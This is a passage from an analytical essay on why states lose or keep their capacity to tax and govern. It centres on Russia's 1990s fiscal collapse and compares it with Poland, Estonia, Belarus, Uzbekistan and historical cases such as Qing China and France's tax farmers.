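The government records 200 in tax but has received goods worth 67, so it cannot pay the pensions it has budgeted for. Workers are owed 100 and get 33. Accurate prices would make nobody richer, and the factory would have to report a loss, the gas company would become a tax debtor, and the workers would expect the factory to close, so all of them have a reason to accept the false price.

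The model also predicts that a demand for cash taxes will take money from wages. In the first quarter of 1998, under pressure from the International Monetary Fund, the tax service collected about five billion rubles more in cash, and overdue wages rose by almost exactly the same amount. The match could be a coincidence, since it covers only one quarter, but the shortage of cash was certainly severe. Brookings' *Russia's Virtual Economy* cites an official commission on large companies' tax debts, which found that the companies had left 29% of their obligations unpaid and met 63% with offsets and goods, which leaves only 8% paid in cash.

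Taxes paid in kind also took spending decisions away from elected governments. In Chelyabinsk, in the Urals, construction companies that could not pay their taxes offered to build something instead, and the city got a subway project whether or not it had more urgent needs. By Lindvall and Teorell's definition, the state lost capacity even where the companies delivered what they had promised, because the companies had chosen what to build.

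*Determinants of Barter in Russia* (2000), which uses a large survey of firms, supports parts of both accounts. It links barter to firms' lack of cash and finds that the state subsidized firms through tax and utility offsets.

### Taxes by negotiation

Moscow depended on regional governments to help collect its taxes. In the early 1990s several of the richer regions disputed Moscow's claims and withheld payments, and the central government's revenue fell from 17% of GDP in 1992 to 11% in 1993. Yeltsin chose to bargain, and in 1994 Tatarstan, which had threatened to declare independence, won the right to keep an extra 25% of its VAT. Sverdlovsk, Yeltsin's home region, cut its total payments to Moscow by nearly 30%. More than half of the 89 regions eventually got agreements of their own.

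Regions without a special deal could still help local firms evade taxes. The Wilson Quarterly's *Love and Taxes in Russia*, which summarizes work by the political scientist Daniel Treisman, explains that Moscow was supposed to receive 35% of the tax on company profits. A governor could ignore hidden profits in return for a contribution to a local fund or to his own retirement. Suppose a firm owes 100 in profits tax, 35 to Moscow and 65 to the region. If it hides the profit and gives the governor's fund 80, the firm saves 20, the governor gains 15, and Moscow loses 35.

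About 70% of the fall in federal tax revenue between 1994 and 1996 came from the profits tax, while receipts from VAT, which was harder to evade, held fairly steady. *Russia's Tax Crisis* (Treisman, 1999) attributes part of the decline to lower tax rates and the recession, and much of the rest to worsening tax administration, which it traces to the way the levels of government shared revenue. *Russia's market distorting federalism* (Eckardt, 2002) finds that regions and large firms also used barter to keep the federal share of revenue in the region. Payments in kind, such as a road or a load of bricks, were hard to divide with the federal government.

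Large companies also negotiated. Easter reports that by the mid-1990s the 20 most profitable provided more than two-thirds of the central government's income, so ministers could not risk ruining them. Viktor Chernomyrdin, prime minister from the end of 1992 to 1998, had run the Soviet gas industry. Under him, favoured firms obtained tax exemptions, lower rates and delays in return for supplying cheap goods to the public sector. The finance ministry estimated in 1997 that these privileges cost nearly $30 billion a year. The government had no unified system of accounts, so private banks handled much of its money. They also lent to it in exchange for controlling stakes in valuable state companies.

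These bargains made some sense because they kept some money coming in when the government had few other ways to get it, and the central deficit fell from 10% of GDP in 1994 to 4% in 1995. But they left the government dependent on a few companies and on world prices for their exports, while Poland was learning to tax the incomes of ordinary households.

### Protection for a fee

Crime and murder rates doubled within a few years of the Soviet collapse. By the mid-1990s Russia had more than 30 murders a year for every 100,000 people, compared with one or two in most of Europe. Among countries not at war, Popov names only South Africa and Colombia as having higher rates. Part of the rise in one of his two series comes from deaths in the war over Chechnya, a region that tried to secede. The police count excludes those deaths, and it also rose steeply.

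The police and courts could not reliably protect property or enforce contracts, so criminal groups sold both services. Alexeev and Conrad point out that a business paying a gang for protection had little reason to pay the state for protection it did not receive. The gangs also made money substitutes more attractive, because cash was easier to seize than a warehouse of pipes. Each loss of control made the others worse, because firms that hid from gangs were also hiding from the tax office, and a government without tax revenue could not pay its police properly.

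Popov estimates that the shadow economy, the part that firms and workers hide from the authorities, grew from 10% to 15% of GDP in the late Soviet period to 50% by the mid-1990s. These estimates are uncertain, and *The shrinking Russian state and the battle for taxes* (Gustafson, 2009) gives a maximum of about 40%.

### How much revenue did the state lose?

Popov writes that between 1990 and 1998 GDP fell by nearly half and state revenue's share of GDP fell by half. Together, these declines would have cut real revenue by about three-quarters. Popov says it fell by two-thirds, while Gustafson says almost three-quarters. Popov also puts revenue at 30% of GDP in 1999, at the bottom of the crisis. If that was half the starting share, the Soviet state would have been raising 60% of GDP, well above the 41% to 47% that McKinnon reports for the late 1980s.

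Cheasty's estimate of 46% for Russia in 1991 is a more plausible starting point. The table combines it with Popov's 30%, first assuming that GDP halved and then using the 45% fall in output that Inter Press Service reports for 1989–98.

| Starting point | Fall in revenue's share of GDP | Fall in GDP | Fall in real revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popov's two halvings | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 46% of GDP, falling to 30% | 35% | 50% | 67% |
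| 46% of GDP, falling to 30% | 35% | 45% | 64% |

Two-thirds is therefore the better figure, and "half" probably overstates the fall in the share. But the sources do not all count the same revenue. Easter's total for 1992 is nearly 30% of GDP and Cheasty's is 46%, perhaps because Easter leaves out pension and other social funds. GDP is also uncertain, because hidden businesses would make the true economy larger than the official one, while Ickes and Gaddy argue that inflated barter prices made it smaller. On any of these figures, Russia lost a much larger part of its income than it would have in a normal recession.

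### Default and recovery

By 1997 the government was borrowing to repay old debts. Its short-term bonds at times paid 100% to 150% interest, according to Boston College's *Book by BC's Easter earns two awards from academic association*. Late that year a financial crisis in Asia frightened investors, and prices for Russia's exports fell. The government abandoned its bargains with companies and regions and tried force. Boris Fedorov, the new head of the tax service, promised to be "like a tank" and threatened to arrest and bankrupt debtors.

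In August 1998 the government defaulted on its domestic debt, suspended payments on foreign debt and let the ruble fall. By the first week of September the ruble had lost more than 75% of its value, according to Gaddy and Ickes (1998), in *Russia*. Prices rose 84% over the year. The Asian financial crisis and cheap oil determined when Russia defaulted, but that crisis also reached Poland, which kept paying its debts and growing.

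Russian GDP grew in 1999, by 3.2% in Pinto and colleagues' early estimate and by 6% in Popov's later figures, although forecasters had expected it to shrink by another 7% to 10%. It then grew by 10% in 2000 and by 4% to 6% a year until 2004. The weak ruble had made imports expensive, so Russians bought domestic goods, and factories earned cash to pay their bills and taxes. Rising oil and gas prices brought in more cash. Barter and arrears dwindled, which Popov says happened despite government policy. The recovery is also evidence against the bleakest version of the virtual economy theory, in which factories could only destroy value, because such factories would have gained little from a weaker ruble.

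Tax reform came too late to have started the recovery, because the economy had already been growing for two years when Russia introduced a flat income tax of 13% in 2001. That year it also made VAT due when a firm supplied goods, whether or not the buyer had paid, which ended the trick with the loans. These changes probably helped the government collect more of the gains from growth, but companies with cash and rising profits would have paid more tax under the old rules as well.

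The same timing weakens the case that centralization rescued the state. Vladimir Putin became president in 2000, after growth had begun. He placed his own envoys over the regions, removed the governors from the upper house of parliament and changed how Moscow and the regions shared revenue. This may have made it harder for governors to withhold taxes, and the state's share of GDP stopped falling. The budget moved into surplus and inflation dropped to 12% by 2004. But high oil prices would have improved the budget under almost any president, and the number of murders kept rising until 2002.

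Popov is more favourable to centralization. He argues that elections weaken a state that has not yet established the rule of law, because the government loses its old means of coercion before courts can replace them, and lobbies then take it over. On this view, Russia had to give up some democracy to avoid disintegration. He concedes that too few countries have moved back towards authoritarian rule to show that doing so rebuilds institutions. His statistics on democracy also measure economic growth rather than a government's ability to collect taxes or prevent murder. Estonia became a democracy, yet it had little bribery and only a small fall in the state's share of GDP.

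Russians lost a good deal politically. The state took over the only national television channel outside its control. Prosecutors charged several of the richest businessmen with fraud and tax avoidance, and some went to prison and others left the country. Putin fought a second war in Chechnya and refused to negotiate with the separatists. *Capital, Coercion and Post-Communist States*, a Montreal Review article on Easter's later book, contrasts Poland, where institutions restrained the state's use of force and the law protected private wealth, with a "predatory" Russia, where force still served politics. In Mann's terms, the Kremlin's despotic power grew along with its power to carry out decisions. In late 2004, after terrorists attacked a school in Beslan, Putin proposed to nominate regional governors himself instead of having voters elect them. Russia's murder rate had begun to fall by then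 but was still many times higher than in most of Europe.

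## Why did some post-communist states keep their capacity?

Russia's neighbours gave up central planning at about the same time as Russia, and most went through inflation and a recession. *The Governance Grenade* (Hamm, Stuckler and King, 2010) compares how far incomes fell. Between 1990 and 1996, income per head dropped by more than 30% in Russia and much of the former Soviet Union. Poland and four other Central European countries lost about 10% and had recovered it by 1994. Estonia lost a fifth of its output and recovered it by 1997.

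These governments also differed in how well they could still collect taxes and enforce rules. Poland and Estonia reformed quickly and kept most of their capacity. Belarus and Uzbekistan have a reputation for keeping theirs under authoritarian presidents who reformed slowly.

### Poland taxed wages while Russia bargained with companies

*Trust and Post-communist Policy Implementation* examines why Poland could raise enough revenue in the 1990s despite its poor tax administration. Poland had copied the Soviet tax system and did not start with better tax officials than the states that lost capacity. About 7,800 state enterprises had paid more than 80% of its taxes. After the government freed prices, inflation eroded the value of tax payments, as it did in Russia, and by one estimate cut real revenue by up to 25% in a year. Tax revenue fell from 28% of GDP in 1990 to 23% in 1991.

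Easter attributes what each government did next to who could stop it from collecting taxes. Polish workers had used strikes against the communist government since 1956, and their trade union, Solidarity, had helped bring it down. In Russia, officials and managers had deserted the Soviet state and taken control of its factories, regional offices and bank accounts. The Polish government therefore had to bargain with workers, while the Russian government had to bargain with governors, company directors and bankers.

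The Polish bargain began as a fight over the *popiwek*, a penalty on state firms that raised wages too fast. The rate in 1991 was 500%, so a firm that went 10 zlotys over its limit owed the government another 50. Eleven railway workers in Słupsk went on hunger strike against it in May 1990, and that November 66 of the country's 70 coal mines struck over wage policy. Many firms ignored the tax, which accounted for nearly half of all unpaid taxes from 1991 to 1993.

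The government gave way in stages. It lowered the tax rate, let firms negotiate exemptions, and abolished the tax in March 1994. A new Tripartite Commission brought ministers, managers and unions together to set public-sector wages. Meanwhile, a personal income tax was replacing the lost revenue. The government raised wages when the income tax took effect so that workers would not feel its full cost at once.

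| Share of Poland's tax revenue | 1990 | 1991 | 1992 | 1993 | 1995 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income tax | 1% | 2% | 20% | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| Corporate income tax | 21% | 28% | 18% | 14% | 9% | 11% |
| *Popiwek* and a levy on state firms | 19% | 24% | 8% | 3% | – | – |

Poles filed 10 million tax returns in 1992 and 16 million in 1996. Russia, with nearly four times as many people, did not receive 10 million until 2000, though the number of returns also depends on who has to file. Easter puts personal income tax at only about 1% of Russian tax revenue, a figure that may leave out what the regions kept. Russia relied on large companies instead, but its profits tax fell from 36% of tax revenue in 1993 to 18% in 1997. The 100 largest debtors owed 40% of tax arrears to the central budget, and many were companies the government had made its bargains with.

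Easter shows convincingly that Poland found a broader and steadier source of revenue, but less convincingly that the pact with labour was the reason. The income tax already provided a quarter of tax revenue in 1993, before the government set up the Tripartite Commission, so only the earlier and looser concessions could have helped the tax get started. Poland also had little choice but to tax households, because it had no oil and gas industry like Russia's. Russia could tax that industry and delay taxing households. Western creditors forgave some of Poland's debt, and Poland entered the 1990s with its own currency and national ministries, which the Soviet republics had to create.

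Political parties are another possible explanation, because in theory they turn voters' demands into policy and keep watch over officials. Polish parties competed fiercely, and no governing party won re-election until 2011, whereas Russia's presidents could win without a party. But Poland's income tax took hold during 18 months when ministers, the president and deputies were fighting over who made policy. They fought because the 1991 election, in which more than 100 parties took part, had produced a deeply divided parliament.

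Trust in officials has a similar difficulty as an explanation. Whether people thought a particular tax was fair seems to have mattered more than their general opinion of officials. Poles paid the income tax with little threat of punishment, which suggests that they trusted the tax office. But in the same years, Polish firms under pressure from their workers refused to pay the *popiwek* to the same government.

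### Did giving firms away ruin the state?

About half of the region's governments privatized state firms by giving citizens vouchers to exchange for shares at little or no cost. Reformers wanted to finish before the communists could return to power. Anatoly Chubais, who ran the Russian programme, later said that vouchers were the only politically possible method, though not the best one.

*Mass Privatization, State Capacity, and Economic Growth in Post-Communist Countries* (Hamm, King and Stuckler, 2012) argues that mass privatization damaged governments. They immediately lost the profits of the firms they gave up and received almost nothing in return. The new shareholders were also too numerous and scattered to control managers, who sold off assets, bartered and left taxes unpaid. As officials' salaries then fell behind, they became easier to bribe, which made taxes even harder to collect.

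Supporters of vouchers had expected the opposite. They thought that governments would save money by no longer propping up wasteful factories, that new private firms would soon pay more tax, and that millions of owners would demand courts to protect their property.

To test their argument, the three sociologists counted a country as a mass privatizer if its programme covered at least a quarter of its large enterprises. Eleven of 25 countries qualified, including Russia, Ukraine and the Czech Republic. They compared countries from 1990 to 2000, controlling for price reform, democracy, oil, war, education, urbanization and initial income. Their abstract refers to 30 countries, but the main regressions cover 24 for government spending and 25 for GDP.

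| Estimated effect of mass privatization, in percentage points | All countries | Former Soviet Union | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending per head, relative to 1992 | −21.1 | −22.8 | +4.1, not significant |
| GDP per head, relative to 1990 | −16.3 | −13.1 | +2.4, not significant |

The 2010 version of the study, which used more years of data, had put the effect on spending at −26.9 points. In both versions, the effect appears only in the former Soviet Union. The study also measures spending, although its theory is about revenue. A government may spend less because voters want it to, or keep spending by borrowing, as Russia did until 1998.

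The sociologists also used surveys of managers in 23 countries as an indirect measure of government quality. Managers in mass-privatizing countries rated their governments as less efficient and their courts as less likely to protect property, and reported paying more bribes. But a regression with 23 observations and nine explanatory factors can easily give a misleading result.

A second test compares individual firms, using interviews with managers in 1999 and 2000. The sample is 4,000 firms in 26 countries in the 2010 paper and 3,890 firms in 24 countries in the published version. The table gives the odds of each outcome at a privatized firm divided by the odds at a state-owned firm in the same group of countries, so a value above 1 means the outcome was more likely at the privatized firm. The last column adjusts for the possibility that governments chose particular kinds of firm to privatize.

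| Odds relative to a state-owned firm | Mass-privatizing countries | Other countries | Mass-privatizing countries, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used barter | 1.78 | 1.09, not significant | 2.41 |
| Had overdue taxes | 1.56 | 1.39 | 1.07, not significant |
| Increased investment | 0.59 | 0.86, not significant | 0.73, not significant |
| Increased sales | 0.64 | 0.82, not significant | 0.84, not significant |
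| Increased employment | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.58 |

Hamm and colleagues take the first figure to mean that privatized firms were 78% more likely to barter, but it is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. If 30% of state-owned firms bartered, odds 1.78 times as high would mean that 43% of privatized firms did, making them 44% more likely to barter.

The barter result is the most convincing, because it is large, remains after the adjustment and does not appear where governments avoided vouchers. The tax result is weaker. Privatized firms were also more likely to owe taxes in the other countries, so the cause may be that tax offices struggled with private firms of any kind. The difference also almost disappears after the adjustment.

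### Did weak states choose vouchers?

Defenders of fast reform drew different conclusions from the same decade. The economist Anders Åslund, whom Hamm and colleagues quote, argued that no country had suffered from reforming too radically, and that things went wrong where reform did not go far enough. John Bennett, Saul Estrin and their coauthors compared methods of privatization across countries and found that vouchers helped growth. But an economy can grow while its state loses capacity, so vouchers could have helped growth even if they damaged tax collection.

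Hamm and colleagues may also have cause and effect reversed. A government too weak to value firms and sell them one by one might have given them away, and would have lost revenue whatever it did. Hamm and colleagues reply that governments chose vouchers for political reasons, and that a weak state could more easily have left its factories alone. They tested whether four early measures of institutional quality predicted mass privatization, and the only significant result was that more transparent governments were more likely to choose it. This is some evidence against the objection, but with 11 explanatory factors and only 22 countries, the test could have missed a real link.

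They then estimated how likely each country was to adopt vouchers, using factors such as ethnic diversity, Soviet membership and recent loans from the International Monetary Fund, and added this estimate to their main regressions. The estimated effect on spending shrank to −12.3 points and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on GDP grew to −42.7 points. Hamm and colleagues emphasize the GDP result, which they interpret as showing that the countries that adopted vouchers would otherwise have done better than average. But the GDP estimate more than doubled after one adjustment, so it depends heavily on the statistical model, and spending is more closely related to state capacity than GDP is.

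Two of the sociologists, Stuckler and King, had made a related claim with Martin McKee that rapid mass privatization raised death rates, and later critics focused on that. *Re-revisiting the mass privatisation–mortality debate* (Gerry, 2012) disputes the claim. The dispute about deaths does not settle whether vouchers weakened tax collection, so the study's own adjustments remain the more relevant check. After those adjustments, there is good evidence that vouchers encouraged barter, but much weaker evidence that they reduced what governments could raise and spend.

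### Estonia, Belarus and Uzbekistan

These three countries are a harder test because an explanation has to cover both a fast-reforming democracy and two slow-reforming dictatorships. Dabrowski's *Thirty years of economic transition in the former Soviet Union* gives yearly reform scores from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, which lent to the region. A score of 1 means the state controlled most prices or trade, and 4.3 means they were as free as in rich market economies.

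| | Estonia | Belarus | Uzbekistan | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers in industry, 1991 | 37% | 32% | 29% | 40% |
| Workers in farming, 1991 | 19% | 12% | 39% | 14% |
| Price freedom, 1992 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Price freedom, 1993 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| Price freedom, 1996 | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Price freedom, 1999 | 4.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Trade freedom, 1999 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

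The evidence of capacity is fairly direct for Estonia, where Popov found little bribery and only a small fall in the state's share of GDP. The evidence for the other two is weaker. Both governments brought back price controls in the late 1990s and kept them for years, which suggests that many firms still obeyed orders. But the scores describe the rules, not whether people followed them. Uzbekistan kept several official exchange rates until 2017, and rules like that usually create a black market. Dabrowski also warns that official statistics are often unreliable in countries that closed themselves off.

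If these reputations are roughly right, the speed of reform cannot be the explanation. Estonia did well with fast reform and the other two with slow reform. Russia's prices were freer than Estonia's in 1992, which counts against Åslund's claim that countries failed because they were too cautious. He could answer that Russia stopped halfway, but then almost any failure could be blamed on too little reform.

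Starting conditions do not reliably predict which states kept their capacity either. Estonia and Russia had the most industrial workforces in the Soviet Union, yet their governments fared very differently. Dabrowski (2023) points out in *A limping transition* that the Baltic states had lived under central planning for 10 to 15 years less than most of the union, so more Estonians could remember a market economy. That may have helped Estonia, but Moldova had the same advantage and fared much worse. Uzbekistan had the opposite history, since Central Asia had no experience of capitalism before the Soviet period.

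Popov's argument that elections weaken a state without the rule of law fits all three states better. If he is right, Estonia would have kept its capacity through its courts, and Belarus and Uzbekistan through the old means of coercion. But this argument could explain almost any state that kept its capacity. To test it, researchers would need to measure how strong courts and police were before the shock.

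### The prospect of joining the European Union

Governments that wanted to join the European Union (EU) had a reason to build effective institutions and faced a penalty for abandoning them. Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and the Czech Republic all joined in 2004. Belarus and Uzbekistan had no prospect of joining, so EU membership cannot explain why they kept capacity.

Even for the countries that joined the EU, the timing suggests that membership mattered more for keeping reforms than for starting them. Estonia had freed its prices by 1993, two years before it applied. Poland's income tax was already working when it applied in April 1994. Both may have acted early in the hope of joining, but the EU also chose countries that had already reformed. Dabrowski describes Baltic membership as a result of rapid reform.

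The prospect of EU membership may have discouraged governments from reversing reforms later. Estonia's scores for price freedom never fell, while Belarus, Uzbekistan and Russia all reversed some reforms in the late 1990s. But Georgia and Kyrgyzstan also kept fully free prices after the late 1990s, although they were not on the way to joining. Price freedom is also a poor measure of whether a government can collect taxes, so the EU's effect on state capacity remains uncertain.

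### Keeping a source of revenue

Hamm and colleagues classify Estonia, Belarus and Uzbekistan as never having carried out mass privatization, and Poland's programme covered only about 10% of its assets. The idea that states kept their capacity by avoiding vouchers therefore fits all four countries, but not the whole region. Latvia, Lithuania and the Czech Republic used vouchers and joined the EU with Estonia, while Bulgaria avoided them and its businesses came to depend on favours from officials.

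Whether a government still had someone to tax may matter more than how firms changed hands. Belarus and Uzbekistan kept their large firms under state ownership, so they could keep collecting revenue from them much as before. Poland kept many of its large firms while the income tax grew. Estonia sold quickly but favoured foreign buyers, partly to guard against Russian influence, and these buyers were more likely to have cash. The Czech government eventually took back many of the firms it had given away and sold them to foreigners. These cases fit McKinnon's warning about giving up state property before a tax service is ready.

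The survey only partly supports the point about foreign buyers. In mass-privatizing countries, the odds that a wholly foreign-owned firm had overdue taxes were less than half those of other firms. In the remaining countries, including Estonia, the survey found no such difference. The explanation is also based on a few countries whose outcomes were already known, which makes it easy to find something they had in common.

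Belarus and Uzbekistan may only have postponed the problem. A government that relies on revenue from state-owned firms has not shown that it can tax private ones. The Soviet Union also raised plenty of revenue until it loosened its control.

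## Which institutional features predicted survival?

The post-communist governments that kept their capacity also seem to have kept a source of revenue. Earlier shocks can help test that explanation and five others: officials hired and promoted on merit, elites with a stake in the central government's income, a manageable size, an outside threat or anchor, and legitimacy that does not rest on the disrupted institution. An anchor is a commitment, such as the prospect of joining the European Union, that makes reforms hard to reverse.

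Any test of which institutional features predicted survival relies on a biased sample. Historians often study Qing China and Meiji Japan because their fates were dramatic, and far fewer study states that encountered a new technology and changed little. If many of those less-studied states were also very large or filled government jobs through patronage, then size and patronage did less harm than the famous cases suggest.

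The shocks also differed. Industrialization enlarged the British tax base over generations, while foreign warships put China and Japan in danger within months. Russia dismantled its own system of tax collection. A feature could help in one of these situations and be useless in another. The cases are not independent either, since Japan's victory in 1895 helped weaken China, and Russia, Poland and Estonia all went through the same collapse of communism.

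Causation also runs in both directions. The European Union admitted countries that had already reformed, and a government that already controls its provinces finds it easier to win over elites and replace patronage with exams. The evidence that a feature helped a state survive is stronger if the state had that feature before the shock.

In a small sample, a feature can appear to predict survival purely by chance. Suppose a researcher tests six features against 11 cases, and each feature is no better than a coin toss at separating the states that kept capacity from those that lost it. Each feature has about a 3% chance of matching nine or more of the 11 outcomes, but the chance that at least one of the six will do so is about 18%. That chance can be much higher if the researcher knows the outcomes when classifying borderline cases.

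### Six features and 11 cases

The table shows which features each state had when its shock arrived or soon afterwards. Bold marks a contradiction, where a state had the feature but lost capacity, or lacked it but kept capacity. The table adds France under Louis XVI, whose monarchy ran out of money in the 1780s for reasons that had little to do with technology. Many entries are matters of judgement.

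| | Capacity | Tax base could shift | Merit officials | Elite stake in central revenue | Manageable size | Threat or anchor | Separate legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant German princes | grew | yes | partly | unclear | yes | yes | yes |
| England under Charles I | fell | no | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | no |
| France under Louis XVI | fell | no | no | **yes** | **yes** | **yes** | unclear |
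| Industrial Britain | held | yes | **no** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Industrial United States | held | yes | **no** | unclear | **no** | **no** | yes |
| Qing China | fell | partly | **yes** | no | no | **yes** | no |
| Meiji Japan | grew | partly | unclear | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Ottoman Empire, 1808–1914 | grew | partly | unclear | **no** | **no** | yes | partly |
| Russia, 1990s | fell | no | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
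| Poland, 1990s | held | yes | **no** | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Estonia, 1990s | held | yes | unclear | unclear | yes | yes | yes |

No case clearly contradicts the idea that a state survives if it can tax whatever replaces its old source of income. But this ability is very close to the outcome it is supposed to explain. Inferring it from the fact that revenue held up would be circular, so the useful evidence is what governments could do before the shock. British tax officers were already taxing beer and tea when factory workers began to buy more of them. Poland, by contrast, built its income tax during the crisis. Japan fits the idea only in part, because its first reforms relied on a tax on farmland.

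Qing China is the clearest case in which merit recruitment did not ensure survival. It chose officials by examination centuries before Britain did, but left them underfunded and poorly supervised. Britain and the United States kept their revenue through decades in which politicians handed out most government jobs.

China also had one central government throughout, so formal centralization did not protect it. It faced a serious outside threat too, as Charles I did when the Scots occupied Newcastle. A threat gives a ruler a reason to build capacity, but it brings him down if he cannot pay for an army in time.

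Russia complicates the argument about legitimacy, because a government can have its own source of legitimacy and still depend on the disrupted institution to function. Boris Yeltsin had won an election and did not need the Communist Party for his right to rule, but his ministries had relied on the Party to coordinate them and make their decisions.

### Why a government may not prepare for a shock

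Much of what a state can do in a crisis depends on what it built earlier. *The origins of state capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009) explains why some governments build so little. In its model, one of two groups in society holds power. In the first period, that group decides how much to spend on registers, tax offices and other fiscal capacity. This spending determines the highest tax rate that any government can enforce in the second period.

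By the second period, the other group may be in power. Whoever rules may face a war or another common need that makes public goods, such as defence, more valuable than anything else the money could buy. Otherwise, the rulers tax the other group and give the proceeds to their own members. The first-period rulers therefore expect a unit of future revenue to be worth:

**expected value of public money = p × V + (1 − p) × [s × a + (1 − s) × b]**

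Here p is the chance of a common need, and V is the value of public spending if it arises. The chance that the present rulers will still be in power is s. They value a unit of money at a if it goes to their own group and at b, which is lower, if it goes to the other. The rulers keep building capacity until the gain equals the cost:

**future national income × (expected value of public money − value of private money) = cost of the next unit of capacity × value of public money today**

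A hypothetical example shows how much depends on politics. The two groups are equal in size and wealth, so private money is worth 1 on average. National income is 1,000, so each extra percentage point of taxing power would bring in 10. The cost of the next point starts at zero and rises by 1 for every point already built. Public goods are worth 2 when the country needs them. The value of a is 1.6 and the value of b is 0.4, except in the row where the groups share power, where both are 1.

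| | Chance of a common need (p) | Chance of keeping power (s) | Expected value of public money | Value of public money today | Percentage points built |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| War likely, calm today | 60% | 50% | 1.60 | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| War unlikely, rulers secure | 10% | 90% | 1.53 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| War unlikely, rulers insecure | 10% | 20% | 0.78 | 1.6 | 0 |
| War unlikely, rulers insecure, power shared | 10% | 20% | 1.10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
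| War likely, crisis already under way | 60% | 50% | 1.60 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

The insecure rulers build nothing, because their opponents would probably take over a better tax office and use it against them. They would build only if they thought the chance of a common need, p, was above about 26%, the point at which p × (2 − 1) exceeds (1 − p) × (1 − 0.64). Here 0.64 is the value they expect from a unit of revenue when there is no common need. A planner who cared equally about both groups would build some capacity however small p was. Sharing power also encourages building, because rulers lose less if the other side takes over.

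A government can therefore have good reason to be unprepared if it thinks a shock is unlikely or does not expect to control the revenue. It also cannot easily catch up once a crisis begins. In the last row, the rulers have the same expectations as in the first, but they build less than half as much because the crisis has made today's money so valuable. Russia was in a similar position in 1992, when it needed money for wages and pensions as well as for training tax inspectors.

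The history of the income tax fits the argument about war. The United States introduced one in 1861, during its Civil War, and Sweden expanded its own in 1903 to pay for more military spending. Besley and Persson also use private credit as a sign of working courts, and find that countries with higher income taxes tend to have more of it. In the model, better courts make the economy richer and so make a tax office more worthwhile. Besley and Persson warn against reading cause and effect into these correlations, because rich countries have more reason to build both courts and tax offices.

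The model fits Qing China less well. Its rulers were secure for most of the eighteenth century, so the model predicts that they would have built a lot of fiscal capacity, but they let revenue per head fall. The difficulty of monitoring distant officials, which the model leaves out, explains this better. The model also assumes that fiscal capacity never declines, so it can explain why a state has little capacity when a shock arrives, but not how Russia lost so much of what it inherited from the Soviet Union.

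### Why French tax farmers could constrain their king

Sharing power protects elites only if they can make the ruler keep the agreement. *Fiscal Crisis and Institutional Change in the Ottoman Empire and France* (Balla and Johnson, 2009) compares two monarchies that relied on tax farmers. Both had large deficits by the seventeenth century, mostly because of war, and both borrowed from the people who collected their taxes.

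This gave each ruler a reason to cheat. He could cancel a tax farmer's contract, keep the money the farmer had advanced, and sell the contract to a competitor. The French crown broke the leases of 26 of the 68 largest tax farms between 1598 and 1655. In a sample of 206 Ottoman contracts between 1535 and 1620, a tenth lasted less than a year. Four partnerships held the contract for the Salonica saltworks one after another in a single year.

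French tax farmers became much harder for the king to cheat. From 1661 the finance minister, Jean-Baptiste Colbert, merged their contracts, and by 1681 a single Company of General Farms held them. In the eighteenth century the company had about 40 main partners, who sold shares in their positions to thousands of investors, including shopkeepers and widows. These investors risked only what they had put in. The company lent to the king by issuing notes that traded on private markets, and at times it held up to a quarter of his long-term debt, so breaking its lease would have ruined his credit. Between 1681 and 1789 the company lost its rights only once, for about four years.

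Ottoman tax farming became more scattered. In 1695 the government began selling contracts for life, and over the next century 1,000 to 2,000 people held them at any time, with another 5,000 to 10,000 subcontractors and financiers below them. A sultan could ruin any one of them without facing a united response. In 1714 the sultan cancelled the contracts in most provinces, then restored them three years later at prices nearly 50% higher. Some holders reacted by leaving their contracts to their children or sending nothing to Istanbul.

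Balla and Johnson attribute the difference mainly to commercial law. French financiers could form an organization that was separate from its members and sell shares in it. Ottoman inheritance law, and the practice of locking property into religious trusts, made it harder to pool large sums. The Ottoman Empire was also bigger, and its tax farmers came from several religious communities. These differences may explain why no single company formed, but not why no regional company formed in Egypt or the Balkans. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of law from the effects of size and diversity.

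The Ottoman sultans also faced limits on their power, but these came from soldiers, who wanted their wages and had little reason to care how well the state collected taxes. In 1589 the janissaries, paid in debased coin, forced the government to execute its chief treasurer, and in 1622 rebels killed Sultan Osman II.

The French arrangement made the crown's promises more credible, and tax farmers paid more for their leases. It also gave Louis XVI fewer options in a fiscal crisis. Earlier kings had defaulted on individual financiers, but he could not do that to a company with so many investors. He therefore summoned the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614, and the Revolution followed. The sultans, whose promises were less credible, continued piecemeal reforms for over a century.

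An elite stake in central revenue can therefore both help and harm a state. The investors in the French company had a stake in one way of collecting taxes, and defended it. Holders of British government bonds cared whether the state could pay them, but much less about which tax the money came from, so Parliament could replace one tax with another without making its lenders oppose it.

### When does fiscal trouble bring down a government?

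Many governments run out of money without falling. In *Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991), the sociologist Jack Goldstone argued that a state breaks down when fiscal distress, conflict among elites and popular unrest occur together. The book covers the English Civil War, the French Revolution and crises in seventeenth-century China and the Ottoman Empire.

In Goldstone's account, population growth links three pressures on the state. As the population grows faster than food production, prices rise and the many taxes fixed in money lose value. Elite families have more sons than there are offices and estates for them, so they compete more bitterly. Wages buy less, and towns fill with young people who are easier to mobilize. Goldstone multiplies measures of the three pressures into a single index. If each doubles, the index rises eightfold, but if one is close to zero,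 the government can probably survive the other two.

Critics have called the theory demographic determinism. Goldstone answers that population growth is dangerous only where institutions are too rigid to adapt to it. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because any state that survives can be called flexible. He also chose his measures knowing when the breakdowns had occurred. Another sociologist, Theda Skocpol, had put more weight on military pressure from abroad, which fits the fall of the Qing better than population growth does.

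France gives a further reason for doubt, because research by the economists François Velde and David Weir, cited by Balla and Johnson, traces its deficits of the 1780s to politics. The crown alone decided what to spend, but the people who would have had to pay had enough power to refuse. Population growth may have made this conflict worse, but a different political system could have raised the money from the same population.

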